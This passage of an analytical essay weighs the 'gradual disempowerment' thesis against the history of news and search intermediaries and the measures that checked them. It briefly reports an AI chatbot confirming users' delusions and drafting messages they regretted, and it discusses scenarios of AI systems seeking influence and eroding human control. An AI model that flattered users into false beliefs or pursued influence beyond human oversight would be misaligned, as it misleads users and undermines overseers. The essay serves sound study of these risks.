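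The best reply is that news has nearly always depended on somebody else's money, usually advertisers', and that the terms of the funding matter more than its source. Meta can threaten not to renew a private contract, but a charge fixed by law is harder to use as a threat. Public funding, the obvious alternative, also creates dependence. Geist (2026), in *From Making Web Giants Pay to Paying Media Giants*, calculates that Canada's latest budget gives culture and news about C$1.5 billion in public money, including half a billion in tax credits for journalists' wages. He sees this as the end of the policy of making platforms pay.

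Even with a legal formula, publishers are still vulnerable to politicians' decisions. Australia's government changed both the rate and the cap on each outlet's share in the weeks before the vote, and Canada's government may give up its law for a concession unrelated to news.

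## What the cases have in common, and how far they fit gradual disempowerment

The table sets the cases side by side under the four questions of rule, application, contest and exit.

| Case | Rule | Application | Contest | Exit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wire editor, 1949 | News agencies, publisher, the editor's taste | The editor, story by story | Colleagues at the paper | Readers could buy a rival paper, often with the same agency copy |
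| Associated Press before 1945 | Member newspapers | Members' votes | The government, in court | Excluded papers could use other agencies |
| Airline screens before 1984 | Airlines that owned the systems | Software | Rival airlines, through regulators | Hardly possible for rival airlines |
| Yahoo's directory | Yahoo's staff | Surfers, site by site | Site owners, with no right to a reply | Easy for users |
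| Google's ranking | Google's engineers | Software | Site owners, against manual penalties only | Easy for users, hard for sites |
| Facebook Trending, 2014–16 | Facebook's managers | Software proposed, editors decided | Former staff, the press, a senator | Users could ignore the list |
| Facebook's and X's feeds | Managers, and at X the owner | Software | Mostly outside researchers | Users can switch feeds but keep the same accounts |
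| AI answers | AI companies | A language model | Difficult, because answers vary | Easy for readers, hard for publishers |
| Community Notes | X's and Meta's engineers | Volunteers' ratings and a formula | Other volunteers | Easy for volunteers |
| Wikipedia | Volunteer editors | Editors, helped by bots | Anyone, on a public page | Editors can copy the text but not the readership |

The biggest change is that people once looked at every story or website, and software now handles nearly every item in search, feeds and AI answers. People still set all the rules that software applies, although the engineers behind AI answers could not write theirs out in full. Readers can usually leave an intermediary, but newspapers, websites and airlines usually can't, because they have to be wherever their customers are looking.

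### Competition was only one of the pressures

Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to push firms to hand decisions to AI, partly because each human expert takes years to train, while a firm can copy software for the price of the computing power. Yahoo's case fits this well, since its surfers could not keep up with the web as a rival's software did.

Politics mattered more at Facebook, which dismissed its Trending editors after accusations of bias and because it wanted to offer the list in more countries. Nothing suggests that it was losing users to a rival with a better automatic list. The wire editors Gieber visited in the 1950s had come to work almost mechanically, though no machines were competing with them.

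Wikipedia has so far refused to follow the trend. Its editors stopped the AI summaries and later banned AI-written articles. The site has survived, though it appears to have lost some search visits to AI Overviews. A charity funded by donations can bear such a loss more easily than a company funded by advertising. Competitive pressure therefore depends on who owns the intermediary, which gives some reason to doubt that every institution would have to give in to it.

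Kulveit and colleagues also predict that firms will stop investing in human skills before machines can fully replace those skills. Facebook did something like this when it dropped its three-source rule and then dismissed the editors it had trained to check stories. Meta may be repeating the mistake in the United States, where it has stopped paying fact-checkers.

### People were still needed, but had less influence

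All of these systems still need people to make the links that Google's ranking uses, the posts that fill feeds, the articles that AI answers draw on, and the ratings that Community Notes relies on. If gradual disempowerment requires machines to replace people throughout a system, it hasn't happened in any of these cases.

Many people still lost influence. Google needs websites but can do without almost any single one, so a publisher that withdraws alone has little effect. Wikipedia's editors, by contrast, could jointly threaten to stop work.

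A system's dependence on people seems to protect them only if they can withhold what it needs, which they usually have to do together. People can therefore lose influence long before a machine can do their work, which makes the gradual disempowerment argument more worrying. But the outcome is also less inevitable, because people who organise may recover some influence while the system still needs them.

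### Did the results drift from what people want?

Testing this claim requires evidence of what people want, which platforms mostly infer from their behaviour. According to *Agentic AI* (2026), they do this because behavioural signals are far more plentiful than ratings and do not depend on how each person uses a rating scale. But these signals cannot distinguish a post someone valued from one that merely held their attention.

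Search shows little sign of drift, since most people choose Google when asked and are about as satisfied with AI Overviews as without them. The evidence is stronger for feeds, because Twitter users did not prefer the political posts that the ranking algorithm showed them. No study has followed the same people's wishes over the ten or twenty years in which a gradual drift might show.

Studies of individuals may also miss changes in a debate as a whole. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) finds that a chronological feed would make political debate less divided into camps, even though the experiment on X found no change in how people felt about the other party. In that analysis, users' attention spreads more evenly over the accounts they already follow. This is weaker evidence than an experiment because it relies on a reconstruction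 of what users would have seen.

### Money, politics and attempts to reverse the change

Economic and political power reinforced each other in several cases. Google's search revenue pays for the default placements that bring it more searches. Nine and News Corp got the Australian government to restore a limit that suited large publishers, and Meta hopes trade talks will free it from Canada's news law. But governments also acted against the powerful side when they opened up Associated Press membership, regulated airline reservation screens and gave publishers control over the use of their content in Google's AI answers.

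Kulveit and colleagues anticipate this reply, arguing that using one institution to correct another may only move the problem, because people then depend on the institution doing the correcting. Australia's new charge is a mild example: it makes newsrooms less dependent on Meta but more dependent on Parliament. That may still be an improvement, because Australians can vote out their government.

"Gradual Disempowerment" also warns that the loss of human influence could become "effectively irreversible". Courts and regulators reversed some of the changes in these cases by ordinary means, and Facebook itself reversed one automation by bringing editors into Trending for two years. But in these cases, people never permanently took back a selection job from software.

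Turning the software off may also not undo its effects, as the experiment on X suggests. People could still unfollow the accounts that the ranking had led them to, so the effects can be reversed, but they may last because few people review their old choices.

### Machines, owners or everyone

People can delegate selection to software without losing control of it, as spam filtering shows. So this history does not necessarily show control passing from people to machines, even though nobody at Google reads an AI Overview before a user does, and a handful of X's own AI accounts write more than half of all published Community Notes.

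A simple spam filter works from the words in a message. Suppose half of all email is spam, and the word "prize" appears in 20% of spam and 1% of other mail. A message containing "prize" has a 0.20/(0.20 + 0.01), or about 95%, chance of being spam. Real filters combine many such clues with the sender's record and other users' reports. They put suspicious messages in a folder that the user can open, whereas newspaper readers had no such access to the stories Mr. Gates rejected. A user who moves a message back to the inbox also helps train the filter.

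Most people welcome spam filtering because they and their email provider both want less spam. Users' control is incomplete, since providers block much of the worst mail before it reaches any folder. Senders may object, as the Republican National Committee did in 2022 when it sued Google, alleging that Gmail was treating its fundraising emails as spam. A federal judge dismissed the claims.

On a second reading, control passed from editors to the owners of platforms. The clearest evidence comes from X. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (Efstratiou, Duskin and colleagues, 2025) reanalysed feeds that Milli and colleagues had collected in February 2023, using those of 188 left-leaning users and 188 similar right-leaning ones. Elon Musk's account appeared in 94 of the chronological feeds and 179 of the ranked feeds. President Biden's official account appeared in 74 of the chronological feeds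 and 68 of the ranked feeds. Six news organisations were among the ten most widely seen accounts in the chronological feeds, but none of the six was in the top ten in the ranked feeds.

Right-leaning accounts gained more visibility from the ranking than others did. That advantage disappeared when Efstratiou and colleagues controlled for how agitating an account's posts were, whether it was verified, and whether Musk had replied to it or reposted it. The comparison does not prove that anyone deliberately favoured Musk, who was already the account that most participants followed. However, Platformer reported that engineers boosted his posts that same month.

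Facebook's owners used their power less personally. Managers decided to show people less political content, and *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (2025) reports the result. Mr. Gates also knew what his newspaper's publisher wanted, but that publisher could influence one paper in Peoria, while a change at Facebook affects news around the world.

A third reading is that control has spread, because far more people can publish. In 1949, a reader who disliked the front page could write a letter, but the newspaper might not print it. Readers can now post a reply, edit an encyclopedia article or rate a note beneath a politician's claim.

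*Democracy Needs Reach* (2026) argues that the freedom to post does not guarantee an audience. Posts once spread mainly when people chose to pass them on, whereas a recommendation system can show a post to strangers because it predicts that they will react. The paper proposes "recommendation floors" to redistribute some of the attention. Schrepel (2026) argues similarly in *The Matthew Effect at Scale* that if AI makes papers easy to write, the increase in new work may concentrate attention on scholars who are already well known.

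The feeds from X show the same pattern. The 376 users saw about 22,900 different accounts in their chronological feeds and 11,800 in their ranked ones. More people can speak than in 1949, but a company's formula has a large influence on who gets heard. No single interpretation fits all of this evidence, because people gained the power to publish, software took over the sorting, and owners kept control over what the software favours.

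### Why AI may be different

Search engines and feeds selected things that people had made for other people to read. *AI Systematically Rewires the Flow of Ideas* (He, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) describes AI as a producer, a mediator and a receiver of information. Google's original ranking was only a mediator. An AI Overview also produces text, and an AI agent that reads the web for its user receives information. If AI did all three jobs, the system might no longer need human links, posts or readers. Earlier intermediaries always needed them, but that would then offer little reassurance. He, Qiu and colleagues think that early intervention could still reverse the harm.

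*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) examines a feedback loop in which AI models learn from people, people come to trust the models too much, and confident false beliefs become entrenched. In simulations, the variety of ideas shrinks before false beliefs become entrenched. WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, also showed a loss of variety around the release of new model versions. The paper treats this as partial support for the hypothesis, but the models' users and their reasons for using them may also have changed at those times.

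Guilbeault, Srinivasa Desikan and Evans (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the New Science of Culture*, call AI both a "mirror" and an "engine" of culture, because the models that measure a culture now also shape it. They think this will make cultural change harder to predict. PageRank had a smaller version of this problem once people began making links to influence its rankings.

The choice of cases is another weakness. Each step from editors to directories, search, feeds and AI answers seems to leave less for people to do, but a history that began with spam filters and telephone directories might look more favorable. Nearly all the cases are also American or European. They can show how people lose or keep influence over information, but not how often either happens, and they provide little evidence about armies, courts or wages, where the gradual disempowerment argument predicts the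 worst harm.

### Other arguments about a slow loss of control

In *What failure looks like*, an earlier account of gradual loss of control from 2019, the AI researcher Paul Christiano distinguishes goals that are easy to measure from goals that are not. A campaign can test many ways of persuading a voter to choose a candidate and keep whichever works best. It is harder to use trial and error to help the voter decide whether that candidate would build the society the voter wants. Christiano expects machine learning to widen this gap, so that institutions get ever better at improving their measured results and worse at serving the purpose behind the measures.

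Facebook's "meaningful social interactions" metric is a good small example, because staff could count comments but couldn't measure their meaning. Facebook later cut the points it gave for anger, which fits Christiano's expectation that people will manage for a while by spotting and repairing bad measures. He fears that the repairs will eventually become too complicated for people, with no clear moment when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong. The cases don't reach that stage, and they provide no evidence for the second half of his account, in which AI systems seek influence for themselves.

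Sahoo (2026) goes further in *Memetic Capture* and calls culture the most dangerous part of gradual disempowerment. He argues that people notice when they lose a job, but a change in culture also changes what they want, so they may never feel the loss. This is possible, but very hard to test, because people's contentment would count as evidence of capture.

Sahoo's claims about social media go further than his evidence. He writes that recommendation algorithms have already shown they can "radicalise political discourse, shift electoral outcomes, and erode institutional trust". He cites only an essay and a book from 2014 for this, which could not have measured what happened in the following decade.

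Later experiments had mixed results. Turning off Facebook's ranking for three months in 2020 did not measurably change political attitudes. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (2026) cites another experiment in which seeing fewer like-minded posts had no measurable effect on attitudes. It also cites a 2021 experiment in which news received through a feed affected people's feelings about the other party. Gauthier and colleagues found that X's ranking shifted opinions on current issues but not party support. The University of St.Gallen, where one of them works, suggests that party loyalty may take longer than a few weeks to change. These experiments support the claim that feeds can change some opinions, but none shows that a feed changed an election result.

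Sahoo also proposes a way to measure how much cultural selection remains in human hands:

selection index = (sum of r × H over all channels) / (sum of r over all channels)

where r is a channel's reach and H is the share of its choices made with meaningful human oversight. If a newspaper with one million readers selects everything by hand (H = 1) and a feed with nine million users selects nothing by hand (H = 0), the index is 0.1. Oversight counts as meaningful only if a person can overrule the software and does so often enough. Facebook's Trending editors, who rejected many of the proposed topics, might well have qualified. The index would show their dismissal as a loss, but it would not register an owner who changed a feed's weights to promote himself, because it measures who applies the rule and ignores who sets it.

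Some critics reply that losing relative power need not be a catastrophe. European aristocrats lost influence as industry grew, but many still lived well, and most other people gained. Humans might likewise prosper alongside more powerful AI systems by owning property and trading under the protection of the law, much as retired people live on their savings. A few critics add that AI systems may deserve moral consideration.

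The newspaper editors' story supports this reply's point that a loss of relative power is not always harmful. Editors lost much of their power over the news, and readers gained faster access to far more of it. But the reply does not show that humans would be safe if they lost power to AI systems. The aristocrats lost power to other people, who shared their needs and could be held to the same laws. Humans who no longer did useful work would have to rely on AI systems to respect their property, and systems that invested better than people could end up owning most of it.

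### Disempowerment in conversations with Claude

Most of this debate concerns whole societies over decades. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for a more immediate kind of disempowerment in 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. Two of them also worked on *Gradual Disempowerment*. *Who's in Charge?* defines a person as disempowered in a situation to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgements are not really their own, or their actions conflict with their values.

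A small Claude model first removed irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated how much each remaining conversation could distort the user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. The researchers saw only summaries of groups of similar conversations. The rates below are approximate.

| What could be distorted | Example of a severe case | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
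|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | Claude confirms a delusion about a government plot | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgements | The user trusts only Claude's moral guidance | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Actions | The user hands over many decisions in different parts of life | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

These conversations could have disempowered someone, but fewer showed signs that it had happened. About 720 conversations (0.048%) showed signs that a user had adopted and acted on a distorted belief, and about 270 (0.018%) showed signs that a user had taken an action out of line with their values. Some users immediately regretted sending partners or relatives messages that Claude had drafted. The true numbers are probably higher, because people may not return to the chatbot to report a regret.

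About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for disempowerment, compared with under 1% of those about software. Users were usually active participants. Anthropic notes that they asked "what should I do?" or "write this for me" and usually accepted the reply.

In a separate set of conversations that users had chosen to rate, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment got more approval than average. Ratings fell below average when users seemed to have acted on Claude's words or judgements against their own values, but not when they seemed to have adopted false beliefs. A company that trained its model only on immediate approval could therefore make the problem worse, much as Facebook did when it rewarded comments. The share of rated conversations with moderate or severe potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025. Anthropic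 cannot tell whether this happened because people were relying on AI more or because different people were giving feedback.

These rates call for some caution, partly because Anthropic was studying its own product with its own model. Over 95% of the model's ratings were within one level of a human's, but the scale had only four levels, and a "moderate" rating would count as matching a "severe" one. The rates for severe cases could therefore be well off.

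The study also measures something different from gradual disempowerment. People can take bad relationship advice from a chatbot and keep their jobs and votes, or lose both despite being well informed. Sharma and colleagues suggest the two could be linked, because if people who defer to AI get more done than people who work alone, important work may come to reflect human values less. The study didn't test this, but it does show that people sometimes willingly hand over their judgement to a service they could leave at any time.

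### Which countermeasures worked

The attempts to restore choice or limit an intermediary's power differ in what they changed and in what kept them going.

| Countermeasure | What it changed | How long it lasted | What it depended on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Associated Press ruling | Who could join | From 1945, still in force in 2019 | A court order that outsiders could check |
| Airline display rules | What could affect a flight's rank | 1984 to 2004 | Rival airlines able to check the formula |
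| Search choice screens in Europe | Little | Since the 2018 Android ruling | Users knowing the alternatives |
| Dutch order against Meta | Apps remember a user's choice of feed | Since January 2026 | A campaign group and daily penalties |
| Australian bargaining code | Platforms paid publishers | About three years at Meta | Meta's willingness to keep carrying news |
| Canada's news law | Google paid, Meta blocked news | Since 2023 | How much each platform needed news |
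| British rules on AI answers | Publishers can withhold pages | Since June 2026 | Other publishers withholding theirs too |
| Community Notes | Readers see corrections, often late | Since 2021 | Volunteers and the platform's owner |
| Wikipedia's refusal of AI summaries | Stopped the trial | Since June 2025 | Editors' ability to stop work or leave |

The longest-lasting measures, the Associated Press ruling and the airline display rules, imposed duties that an outsider could check. Australia's first code was harder to check because its contracts were secret, and it lasted only as long as Meta was willing to pay.

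But these duties may have lasted partly because the problems were simple. Membership is a yes-or-no question, whereas nobody has agreed on what a fair news feed would look like. The British rules contain both kinds of duty. A publisher can see whether its article appears in an AI answer, but will find it much harder to prove that Google lowered its ranking to punish it for opting out.

In the Bing experiment, changing the default also did more to weaken Google than offering an optional choice. But it may be a worse way to give people what they want, because some people keep a new default only through inattention.

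Community control has a mixed record. Wikipedia's editors have kept their role without owning the site, but DMOZ's volunteers lost theirs. Contributors to Community Notes have access to open data and are free to leave, but X can keep the program running without them by replacing their notes with ones written by its own software.

Optional choices did worst overall, but they seem to have done better where people could easily see the alternative, as with the chronological tab on X, or already knew it, as with Yandex in Russia.

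The Dutch order obliged Meta to remember a user's choice, and anyone can test whether it does by closing the app and opening it again.
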